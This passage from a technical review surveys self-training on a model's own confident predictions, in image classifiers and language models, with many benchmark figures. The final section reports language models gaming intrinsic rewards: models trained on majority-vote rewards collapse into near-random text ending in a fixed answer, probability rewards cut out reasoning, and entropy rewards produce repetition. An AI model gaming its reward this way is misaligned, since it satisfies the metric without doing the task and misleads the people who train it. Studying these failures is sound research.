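Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, tested semi-supervised learning with unlabelled photographs from outside the classifier's classes. They trained classifiers to recognise the six animals in CIFAR-10, with 400 labelled photographs of each. The unlabelled photographs came from four classes, and they varied how many of the four were among the six animals. With no overlap, all the unlabelled photographs showed aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks. A classifier with only animal labels must mislabel every one of these, so the precision of the kept data is zero at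 any confidence threshold.

As the overlap shrank, accuracy fell for all the methods they tested, including pseudo-labelling with a confidence threshold. With enough mismatch, it could be lower than with no unlabelled photographs. They did not adjust the training settings for the mismatched data, and note that doing so might have narrowed the gap. A year later, *RealMix* (2019) reported a method that still improved on labelled-only training under a significant mismatch.

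Oliver and colleagues also found that weak comparisons had exaggerated the benefits of unlabelled data. An earlier paper had reported that one method cut error on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 12.4%. When Oliver and colleagues tuned the labelled-only classifier as carefully as the method, the method cut error from 20.3% to 16.4%. Pseudo-labelling had an error of 17.8%. A network first trained on ImageNet, a different labelled collection, had an error of 12.1% without using any unlabelled photographs.

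The broadest test of realistic shifts is WILDS 2.0, a set of tasks in which the test data come from, for example, a different hospital or later years. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, compared ordinary training on labelled data with three kinds of self-training. Pseudo-Label, the 2013 method, and FixMatch both update their pseudo-labels in every batch. Noisy Student first trains a teacher model fully on the labelled data, uses it to label the rest, and trains a student on the result, renewing the labels only a few times. The table shows scores on the shifted test data for four image tasks (higher is better):

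| Task and shift | Ordinary training | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | 82.0 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 |
| Land use in satellite images, later years (worst region) | 34.8 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs, new cameras | 32.2 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| Wheat heads in field photographs, new fields | 50.5 | 42.7 | not tested | 49.3 |

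The eight datasets also include text and molecules. Pseudo-Label could be applied to seven of them and beat ordinary training on one, by a negligible 0.3 points. FixMatch beat ordinary training on none of four datasets, and Noisy Student did so on two of six. These results are noisy. At the new hospital, the accuracy of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned every method on labelled data from a further distribution, such as another hospital, and a developer may not have such data.

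Pseudo-Label and FixMatch both raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.3% at the hospitals that supplied the labelled slides. At the new hospital, Pseudo-Label lowered accuracy by 14 points and FixMatch by 11. Testing only at the original hospitals would not have exposed this failure.

The unlabelled images contained useful information. For the satellite task, Sagawa and colleagues also had the true labels of the "unlabelled" images, and training on those raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 58.7%. The best pseudo-labels gained only three of those 24 points. Unlabelled images can also help without pseudo-labels. On the tissue slides, a method that used them only to learn general visual features before training on the labelled slides reached 91.4% accuracy.

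Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch may have done worse than Noisy Student because it constantly updates its pseudo-labels. FixMatch starts using its predictions before it has learned the labelled data properly, which gives early mistakes more time to spread. They did not test this explanation by changing only the timing.

On DomainNet, a standard benchmark where a classifier trained on photographs has to recognise sketches of the same objects, the same implementations of self-training all beat ordinary training, and FixMatch did very well. A method's success on one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

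### Adapting a classifier while it is in use

Self-training can also continue after a classifier is deployed. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a classifier to incoming images by lowering the entropy of its predictions. For each batch, the method first recalculates the averages and variances used to normalise the network's internal signals. It then makes its predictions, computes their average entropy, and adjusts certain scaling and shifting parameters, less than 1% of the total, to lower that entropy. The adjusted network handles the next batch. Tent has no confidence threshold, so every image contributes. Training moves probability towards whichever class the model already prefers.

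Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues chose entropy because, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct. On the most heavily corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a classifier without adaptation had an error of 67.2%. Tent cut this to 37.3%, but recalculating the averages and variances alone cut it to 42.6%, so about four-fifths of Tent's improvement came from a step that doesn't use confidence. Pseudo-labelling with a tuned threshold reached 41.2%.

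Tent also helped a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers read handwritten digits, cutting its error from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass through the data. But when a classifier trained on handwritten digits read house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Another method, which also kept training on the labelled handwritten digits, lowered the error to 38.7%.

These runs were short. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a stream of 7.5 million images in which one type of corruption gradually gives way to another, such as blur to noise, while the difficulty stays constant. They ran it at three levels of difficulty and measured average accuracy:

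| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculated averages and variances only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA: entropy filter | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA: entropy filter and a penalty for moving away from the original model | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb: entropy filter and a reset to the original model every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

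ETA is the clearest test of a confidence filter here. It learns from an image only if the entropy of the prediction is below 40% of the maximum and the prediction differs enough from the average of earlier ones. On the easy stream, ETA was more accurate than no adaptation. On the medium stream, its accuracy fell to 1.1% with the same filter and threshold. EATA and RDumb also use this kind of filter, so their link to the original model, not the filter, kept them from collapsing.

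A short trial would have missed the problem, because ETA looked stable on an older benchmark with a tenth as many images, where it scored 43.8% accuracy, compared with 18.0% without adaptation. EATA's penalty wasn't reliable either. With a different network, a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium stream, while the same network scored 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with RDumb.

The corruptions change gradually, but the theorem on gradual shifts gives no guarantee here because even the first images in the stream are far from the clean training photographs. Gradual self-training did help in the portrait experiment by Kumar and colleagues, where the sequence began with portraits close in date to the labelled ones.

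*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found the long-run problem on artistic renderings and DomainNet as well as on corrupted photographs. The problem also occurred in newer methods that take pseudo-labels from a slowly changing average of past versions of the model, although this averaging should in theory prevent it. The paper criticises resets because accuracy drops sharply after each one, and because the best interval between resets probably differs from stream to stream.

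### Why accuracy rises and then falls

The precision of a model's initial pseudo-labels cannot explain the whole benefit of training on its confident predictions. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on noisy photographs from ImageNet after discarding every training image that the model had initially classified correctly, 45% of the total. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they kept all the training images. It rose by 7.9 points even when they removed every training image whose true class was among the model's ten best guesses.

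They found an explanation in the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts images before classifying them. Lowering entropy makes these representations cluster more tightly. At first the clusters stay close to the averages for the corresponding classes in the original training data, and accuracy rises. After many more steps the clusters drift away from those averages, and accuracy falls. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling, so tighter clusters don't indicate that accuracy is improving.

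The drift is more informative. While accuracy was falling, the drift's correlation with the change in accuracy was −0.79 across datasets. Measuring it requires the original training data, or at least the class averages, but no labels for the new images. A developer could therefore use it as a warning of collapse, although Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured it on only 16 classes.

One method estimates accuracy when the original data are unavailable by counting how many predictions change while the model adapts. It gives more weight to a change if the model was initially confident, then converts the total into an accuracy using a curve fitted on labelled images. On 23 datasets, its estimates were wrong by 5.75 percentage points on average, about 30% less than with the next best method. But the curve gives an accuracy of about 76% when no prediction changes, so a classifier that made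 the same mistakes throughout would receive a high estimate.

### Anchored Confidence

If collapse comes from forgetting what the model got right earlier, one repair is to store the earlier predictions. Networks that train on partly wrong labels tend to learn the correct patterns first and memorise the errors later. Joo and Klabjan use this tendency in their method, Anchored Confidence, which works as follows:

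1. The model predicts a class for each unlabelled image in a batch. The method updates its threshold $\delta$, a running average of confidence, from the average confidence $\bar c$ in the batch: $\delta_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,\delta_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,\bar c$.
2. If the confidence for an image is above $\delta$, the method adds one vote for the predicted class to a tally that it keeps for that image. Otherwise the tally stays as it was.
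3. The training target for the image gives a weight of 0.7 to the current prediction and 0.3 to each vote in the tally.
4. The model trains on these targets, and the process repeats.

Suppose an image has four votes for "deer" from earlier rounds, and the model now confidently predicts "horse". "Horse" gets 0.7 for the current prediction and 0.3 for its new vote, for a total of 1.0, while "deer" gets 1.2 from its four votes at 0.3 each. Training therefore pulls the model back towards "deer". If the earlier votes were wrong and the new prediction is right, the same rule slows the correction.

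Anchored Confidence trains on uncertain images, which FixMatch excludes. If an image's tally is empty, the method still trains on the image's current pseudo-label, at a weight of 0.7. It uses confidence only to choose which predictions to add to the tally. Its moving threshold also admits early predictions, few of which would pass a fixed threshold.

The guarantee concerns the class with the most votes. If an image has received $Q$ votes, and the predictions behind them had an average probability $\bar p$ of being right, with $\bar p$ above one half, then the probability that the leading class is wrong is at most

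$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{Q}{2}\big(2\bar p-1-\ln 2\bar p\big)\right)$$

With 100 votes, the bound is about 0.15% when $\bar p$ is 0.8, but 41% when it is 0.6. Joo and Klabjan point out that a developer can make $\bar p$ larger by raising the threshold, though this leaves fewer votes. The increase in $\bar p$ again requires accuracy to keep rising with confidence. The proof also assumes that whether a prediction is right doesn't depend on whether it was right in earlier rounds. Confirmation bias violates this assumption, because the model has trained on its earlier predictions.

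Joo and Klabjan report relative improvements of 8% and 16% over plain self-training. The 8% is the average reduction in test error on three sets of shifts, such as from product pictures to clip art or from computer-generated images to photographs. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. The 16% is the relative gain in accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

The gains were largest where plain self-training collapsed. On photographs with three kinds of noise at the most severe level, the original model was right 2% to 3% of the time. Plain self-training reduced this to between 0.3% and 1.7%, while Anchored Confidence raised it to between 23% and 27%. The theorem probably doesn't explain the start of this recovery, because when only 3% of predictions are right, more than half of the confident predictions can be right only if fewer than 6% of all predictions are confident.

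### Neighbours and class balance

Other methods correct a pseudo-label by comparing an image with similar ones. Neighbourhood reciprocity clustering, or NRC, finds the images whose internal representations are closest and favours labels that agree with theirs. Joo and Klabjan compared this with their own method and with early-learning regularisation, which remembers all past predictions regardless of confidence. These are the average accuracies on the three sets of shifts:

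| Method | Office-31 | OfficeHome | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | 80.5% | 61.6% | 67.8% |
| With memory of all past predictions | 80.8% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
| With Anchored Confidence | 81.4% | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| NRC | 87.4% | 63.9% | 74.3% |
| NRC with Anchored Confidence | 89.1% | 68.0% | 83.7% |

Using confidence to choose which predictions to remember made less than one point of difference on each dataset, and on VisDA it was worse than remembering all of them. However, Joo and Klabjan used the best setting for each dataset when they tested the method that remembers everything, but a single setting for Anchored Confidence. Using neighbours (NRC) helped more on two of the three datasets, and the combination was best on all three. NRC needs more computation because it stores and searches the representations of many images.

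Average accuracy can hide classes that the model has almost stopped recognising. On VisDA, the version that kept all past predictions averaged 71.9% but classified only 0.4% of trucks correctly, compared with 16% for Anchored Confidence. A single threshold can make this worse, because easy classes supply most of the confident pseudo-labels. In 2018 Yang Zou and colleagues proposed class-balanced self-training, which sets a separate threshold for each class so that the same fraction of predictions passes in every class.

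Sohn and colleagues tested a related correction called distribution alignment. It multiplies each class probability by the share of that class in the labelled data, divides by the average probability the model has recently given the class, and rescales the results to add up to one. With four labels per class on CIFAR-100, this cut FixMatch's error from 50.0% to 40.1%. The labelled and unlabelled data had the same class proportions, so the correction pushed the predictions towards the correct proportions.

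Under label shift, distribution alignment pushes predictions towards the wrong class distribution. In the hospital example, where the share of sick patients fell from 50% to 5%, the old classifier gives later patients an average probability of 28% of being sick, and alignment pushes this average back towards 50%. For a patient with the symptom, it raises the confidence in "sick" from 89% to 95%, although the true probability is 30%. A threshold of 0.95 therefore accepts these patients, whom it would have rejected without alignment.

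Rewarding a model for using all the classes evenly didn't prevent collapse on a long stream of corrupted images. Press, Schneider and colleagues tested a method that does this, and its accuracy averaged 22.2% on the easy version of the stream, compared with 34.1% for a model that never adapted.

Neighbour-based correction assumes that nearby images have the same label, much like the expansion condition in the theory of self-training, but it assumes nothing about how common each class is. Its weakness is that the same network produces both the distances and the pseudo-labels. If a shift moves most truck images close to bus images in the network's representation, most neighbours of a truck mislabelled as a bus will also be labelled "bus".

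## Experiments that fine-tune language models on their confident answers

Most self-training experiments with language models collect pseudo-labels on familiar kinds of question and then test the trained model on other tasks. These tests measure whether the training carries over to the new tasks, but not whether confidence can pick out correct answers on them, because the pseudo-labels all come from the familiar questions.

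### Training on majority answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed majority voting over sampled solutions and suggested using the agreed answers as training data. Later that year, Huang, Gu and colleagues did this with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. They sampled its solutions to questions from six datasets and trained it on those that reached the majority answer. They presented each solution in four formats, two of which gave only the final answer, so that the model would not depend on one style of prompt.

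| Dataset | One solution, before | One solution, after | Vote of 32, before | Vote of 32, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A2 (logical inference) | 58.9% | 65.3% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
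| ANLI-A3 (logical inference) | 60.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

On GSM8K, training made a single solution from the model about as accurate as a vote among 32 solutions from the original model.

Huang, Gu and colleagues also trained one model on all six datasets and tested it on six others. Accuracy rose on all six test datasets, but the three tasks they describe as significantly different from the training tasks gained only 1.0 to 3.2 points, while the other three gained 3.8 to 10.4. The largest gain was on ANLI-A1, the easiest part of a dataset whose harder parts were in the training data.

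UL2, a smaller and weaker public model, gained much less. The majority vote among its solutions was right on only 6.4% of GSM8K test problems, so most of its pseudo-labels for that dataset were probably wrong. Training raised the vote's accuracy to 7.9% on GSM8K but slightly lowered it on ARC-Challenge.

Later methods did not always improve performance on new tasks. *ReGenesis* (2024) reports that existing methods such as STaR lowered performance on six unfamiliar tasks by about 4.6% on average, while its own method, which builds each solution from general reasoning guidelines, raised it by about 6.1%. *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging* (2025) found a similar decline after using an answer key to remove wrong solutions, so wrong pseudo-labels can't be the only cause of losses on new tasks.

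### Five rounds of self-training

Huang, Gu and colleagues noticed that the best sampling temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after training. (A higher temperature makes a model's outputs more varied.) They believe that training had reduced the entropy of the model's output, which would make it more confident. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) later tested whether such extra confidence is justified.

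The researchers' standard procedure has no confidence filter, so it serves as a baseline for judging one. Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered 3,000 factual questions once each. The researchers fine-tuned it for two passes over all its answers, and the new model then answered the same questions. They did three runs of five rounds each and tested the models on 600 multiple-choice exam questions. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter of its chosen option, corrected for its general preference for certain letters.

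The original model had an average confidence of 96.3% but an accuracy of 57.3%, which left little room for it to become more overconfident. Sumit and colleagues therefore first calibrated it by temperature scaling on half of the test questions. They applied the same scaling to the final model and subtracted its accuracy on the other half from its average confidence there. They then swapped the halves and averaged the two results. They call this average calibration drift. A positive drift means that the model has become overconfident, and a negative drift means underconfident.

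After five rounds, accuracy had fallen slightly, from 0.573 to 0.567, and so had AUROC, from 0.711 to 0.704. Calibration drift was +0.049. On the 120 questions where the model was most confident, a fifth of the total, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800, so about 24 answers were wrong, up from 16. A strict filter selects from this group, so its error rate would have risen by half while AUROC barely changed.

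### Why one pass over exact samples is neutral

Training a model on its own answers does not have to make it more confident. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$. Cross-entropy training on that answer moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)$, which makes the answer more likely. If the answers are exact samples from the model, the average direction is

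$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)=\sum_y\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one, whatever the parameters are.

For example, suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. Training on A raises A's log-odds in proportion to 0.3, which is one minus A's probability. Training on B lowers them in proportion to 0.7. A comes up more often but has a weaker effect each time, so the two effects cancel, whether or not A is correct: $0.7\times0.3-0.3\times0.7=0$. A majority filter removes B from the data, so training only raises A's log-odds.

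The argument applies to the average update at the model's current parameters. Individual samples still change the model randomly, and the standard procedure differs from exact sampling in two ways.

Training repeatedly on the same sampled answers can make a model overconfident. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards its sampled answer, so that answer is no longer a fresh sample from the current model. In the extreme case, training continues until the model is certain of whichever answer it sampled. If it initially gives A a probability of 70% and B 30% on each of many questions, it becomes certain of A on about 70% of them and of B on about 30%. If A is always correct, the model is then right about 70% of the time but 100% confident every time.

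The other is truncated sampling. Sumit and colleagues generated answers with a common setting called top-p, which here keeps only the most likely next tokens that together reach 95% probability. If one token has a probability of 96%, the sampler always picks it, and the alternatives never enter the training data. Training then pushes the 96% towards 100%. The top token had at least 95% probability at 73% of the steps in the original model and at 90% after five rounds, so the truncation became more severe.

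Sumit and colleagues tested both explanations by measuring the entropy of the answers that the model generated for training. The standard procedure kept 79.5% of the entropy per round. Turning truncation off raised this to 85.6%, and training on each answer only once raised it to 94.4%. Training twice on a random half of the answers takes as many steps as training once on all of them, but it kept only 88.1%, so the amount of training doesn't fully explain the difference. With both changes, entropy stayed flat as the argument predicts, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later, though they ran this version only once. The model also ended underconfident on the exam questions, with a drift of −0.073, so stable entropy on one task did not keep it calibrated on another.

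Departing from exact sampling can also improve accuracy. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on their own solutions to about 10,000 programming problems, without checking whether the programs worked. They adjusted the sampling temperature and cut off unlikely tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of newer problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing the original model's sampling temperature without fine-tuning raised it to at most 43.5%. They argue that the training removes unlikely mistakes where the code allows only one continuation, while preserving variety where several approaches could work. Because accuracy can rise without any check for correctness, a gain after self-training is weak evidence that a filter selected correct answers.

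### Keeping the more confident half

A confidence filter is another departure from exact sampling, because it favours answers that the model already considers likely. Sumit and colleagues tested one by training on the more confident half of the answers in each round. The fair comparison is with a random half, which involves the same amount of training:

| Training for five rounds | Calibration drift | AUROC | Accuracy, most confident fifth |
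|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.711 | 86.7% |
| All answers (standard) | +0.049 | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| Random half | −0.003 | 0.721 | 81.7% |
| More confident half (one run) | +0.046 | 0.725 | not given |
| One pass over all answers | −0.017 | 0.727 | 84.4% |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 88.3% |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 90.8% |
| Half replaced by reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 88.1% |

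Training on the confident half made the model overconfident, while training on a random half left it calibrated on average. The filter also reduced entropy faster, with the model keeping 83.0% of its entropy per round compared with 88.1% for the random half. The difference in drift is more than twice the variation between runs of the random half, but the filtered version had only one run and one selection rule, and Sumit and colleagues call the finding a warning, not a result. The finding is consistent with Fu and colleagues' proof that filtering by confidence can prevent collapse, because a model can avoid collapse and still become overconfident.

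The two methods with the highest AUROC counteract the model's existing tendencies. Focal loss multiplies the penalty for each token by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $\gamma$ is a setting, so the model learns least from tokens it already predicts confidently. The other method trains on two samples per question, which sometimes give different answers and so discourage certainty in either. With three runs, Sumit and colleagues could not separate the benefit of focal loss from that of training less.

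Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, also had success discarding the most confident examples. Their small model, Gemma 4 E2B, writes its own questions and answers from topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". It keeps a question only if it gets the same answer when solving it again from scratch and when solving a reworded version. It then samples several more solutions and discards the question if they all agree with that answer, because the model has little left to learn from it. In training, a copy of the model gets the generated answer and reasoning as input, and the model being trained learns to match the copy's token probabilities without that input.

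On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the original model scored 37.5%. Training without a filter raised this to 42.7%, using the consistency check raised it to 45.4%, and discarding the unanimous questions raised it to 47.7%. Training without a filter thus produced about half of the total gain. Discarding unanimous questions also removes any mistake the model makes every time, but a mistake it makes most of the time can pass both checks.

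In another test, Sick and colleagues removed the filters and replaced some of the generated answers with wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 38.8% with none replaced, 38.1% with a quarter replaced, 35.4% with half and 33.1% with three quarters. Fine-tuning became worse than no fine-tuning somewhere between a quarter and a half. That point would differ for other models and tasks, and some of the answers that weren't replaced were presumably wrong too.

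These experiments tested distribution shift only after training. A model trained on topics from three benchmarks gained 0.8 points on average across four others, but lost 4.9 points on a set of hard maths problems.

Filtering can also undermine attempts to teach a model about its own confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained Gemma 3 to state how often its sampled answers agreed. The original plan kept only examples with the majority answer. Nearly all the remaining examples had high confidence, and the training failed. Without the filter, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.774 on new questions of the same kind, but this was also a single run.

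### Recalibrating without labels

If training makes a model more confident without changing its accuracy, a developer can try to reverse the change by rescaling. Sumit and colleagues did this with entropy matching. They first calibrated the original model with a temperature $T_0$, using labels. After each round $g$, they chose a new temperature $T_g$ that restored the original average entropy on the $n$ test questions:

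$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H\big(\text{model }g,\,x_i,\,T_g\big)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H\big(\text{original model},\,x_i,\,T_0\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for question $x_i$ after rescaling. Only the original calibration needs labels. For the model trained with focal loss, entropy matching reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 obtained by refitting the temperature on labels. For the model trained on half reference answers, ECE fell from 0.192 to 0.074. For the standard procedure, ECE was 0.090 with or without the correction, because the drift was small compared with the error that remained after calibration.

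In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust a post-trained model's confidence to match that of its base model, which is usually better calibrated. They use only questions on which both models give the same answer. When the answers differ, the base model's confidence applies to its own answer, so matching it makes the post-trained model underconfident. On MMLU, the method cut a 12-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.8% from temperature scaling with labels.

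Both methods only rescale confidence, so they generally cannot fix a bad ranking. Average entropy contains no information about which answers are correct. For the standard procedure, AUROC was 0.704 before entropy matching and 0.699 after. A filter that keeps the most confident fifth of answers would still keep nearly the same ones.

Entropy matching also depends on stable accuracy. Sumit and colleagues used the same test questions in every round, and accuracy on them hardly changed, so the original average confidence remained appropriate. If a developer calibrated a model on questions it gets right 80% of the time and matched that entropy on questions it gets right 30% of the time, the model's average confidence would stay near 80%. Sumit and colleagues trained on short factual answers and tested on multiple-choice exams, but they did not change the questions that supplied the pseudo-labels.

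Calibration can also go out of date when a model revises its answers without retraining. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, criticise and rewrite their own answers to MMLU questions over several rounds. Calibration error tended to rise, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were less accurate. Calibrating once, after the last round, gave the lowest error, although the abstract recommends calibrating after every round. Calibrating only at the start left a high error, probably because the later revisions changed the models' confidence. The study isn't direct evidence about training on filtered answers, because its fine-tuned versions of the models learned from an outside dataset.

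### Confidence in the reasoning

Training on a correct majority answer can still teach a model bad reasoning, because the solution that led to the answer may contain errors. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* gives an example in which a model correctly picks 0°C as the freezing point of water but calls 32 degrees Fahrenheit the boiling point. Many solutions to graduate-level science questions contained such errors even when their answers were correct and high-confidence.

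The paper's method, CORE-PO, scores the reasoning as well as the answer. The model generates five solutions to a question. For each, it estimates the probability that the reasoning is correct and the probability that the answer is correct given that reasoning, and the product of the two is the confidence score. Training then makes the model prefer solutions with higher scores. The table compares this with Prasad and colleagues' approach of preferring majority answers, using Llama 3.1 8B and one solution per question:

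| Test | Original model | Majority answers | CORE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.2% | 85.7% | 86.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.5% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.4% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| MATH, hardest level | 22.6% | 25.1% | 24.6% |
| Predicting the output of Python functions | 34.8% | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzle) | 7.2% | 8.3% | 18.8% |

CORE-PO gained most on the last two tasks, which were not in the training mix. With eight solutions per question, however, majority voting did better on the Python task, at 50.0% compared with 48.0%. On Game of 24, the original model reached 21.0% when it used the same confidence score to choose the best of eight solutions, and CORE-PO training raised this only to 22.1%. As in the GSM8K results for PaLM, much of the training's benefit came from making a single answer almost as good as the best of several.

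CORE-PO also increased confidence faster than accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, average confidence in the reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the share of solutions whose reasoning a separate OpenAI model judged correct rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%. The gap grew from about 5 points to about 13.

### Questions that get harder each round

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues used pseudo-labelled data that was itself shifted from the original training data. They first trained a 14-million-parameter model on correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written in reverse. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems one digit longer, then trained on its answers and all the earlier data. It reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits without any filter.

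Getting from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 such rounds. If each round made 1% of the correct labels wrong and none were later corrected, only 43% would be correct at the end, so the model must have made very few mistakes at each new length. It made more mistakes on multiplication and on finding the shortest path through a maze, and training without a filter failed as the errors accumulated. Filtering the answers by length and by majority vote allowed the model to keep improving.

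This is the most direct evidence here that agreement can select useful training data under a shift, but the conditions were favourable. Lee and colleagues knew the difficulty of every problem, kept the original correct examples in the training data, and raised the difficulty in small steps. They found that this gradual schedule was crucial and that models could fail catastrophically without one. Kumar and colleagues' theory of gradual self-training also requires small steps. A developer facing a new subject or a new kind of user often cannot order the questions from familiar to unfamiliar.

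## Experiments that reward language models for agreement or certainty

Reinforcement learning can use a model's confidence as the reward, as well as to filter training data. This intrinsic reward rises whenever the model becomes more certain or more consistent, whether or not it becomes more accurate, so a rising reward is not evidence that training is working.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

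In each training step, the majority-vote method of Shafayat and colleagues works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 maths problems.
2. For each problem, the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Solutions with no readable answer do not vote.
3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 if it does not.
4. Training compares each reward with the average for the same problem. It makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
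5. The updated model solves the next 16 problems, and its new votes supply the new labels.

If 20 of the 32 solutions agree, the average reward is 0.625. Each of the 20 scores 0.375 above the average, and each of the other 12 scores 0.625 below it. If all 32 agree, every reward equals the average and the problem has no further effect on the model. The method sets no minimum vote share, so even a weak majority supplies a label.

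Test-time reinforcement learning, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same reward to the test questions. Because the model trains on the same questions it is later tested on, its score measures how well it adapted to those questions, which may differ from how well it would do on new ones.

### Rewarding certainty

Other intrinsic rewards need no vote, because they use the probabilities the model assigns while writing a single solution. In 2025 Xuandong Zhao and colleagues proposed a reward called self-certainty, and Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues proposed one based on entropy. He and colleagues compared four such rewards with the majority vote. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in a solution, $p_t$ the model's probabilities for the token at position $t$, $y_t$ the token it chose, and $U$ a uniform distribution over all tokens:

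| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Little uncertainty at the average position |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac1T\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Choosing tokens the model considers likely |
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | A high probability for the whole solution |
| Self-certainty | $\frac1T\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\parallel p_t)$ | Probabilities far from uniform |

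The entropy reward and self-certainty can rank predictions differently. Suppose there are only three possible tokens. One prediction gives them probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and another gives them 90%, 9.99% and 0.01%. The entropy reward is higher for the first prediction (−0.11 against −0.33), but self-certainty is higher for the second (2.77 against 1.98) because it increases sharply when any token's probability gets close to zero.

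### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on three separate sets of competition problems. At its best, the model trained on majority votes was about twice as accurate as the original. When trained on MATH or on 919 older AIME competition problems, it essentially matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with the answer key. When trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, its accuracy at first rose as quickly as with the answer key, but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at roughly three quarters of the answer-key model's final accuracy and then fell.

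As accuracy fell, agreement among the model's solutions and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model both jumped. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earns the full reward because every vote is unanimous when all solutions end in the same answer. Training on MATH collapsed similarly when it ran for more than two passes through the data.

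He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with each of the five rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the number of solutions per problem, the batch size for each update, and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

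The rewards failed in different ways. The probability reward led to very short solutions. If each token has a probability of 99%, a 100-token solution has a total probability of 37% and a 500-token solution has less than 1%, so the model can raise its reward by leaving out reasoning. The two entropy rewards led to repetition. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 400 repeated tokens that the model can predict almost perfectly cuts the average to about 0.1. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded more slowly, but self-certainty improved the model very little.

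Training on majority votes collapsed sooner when more solutions were sampled per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions and within 220 with 16, but with eight or fewer it did not collapse during the full pass through the data. A larger vote reduces sampling noise, but He and colleagues argue that it also strengthens the push towards the majority answer. Splitting each batch into many small updates, so that the rewards came from an outdated version of the model, caused collapse within 20 steps. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

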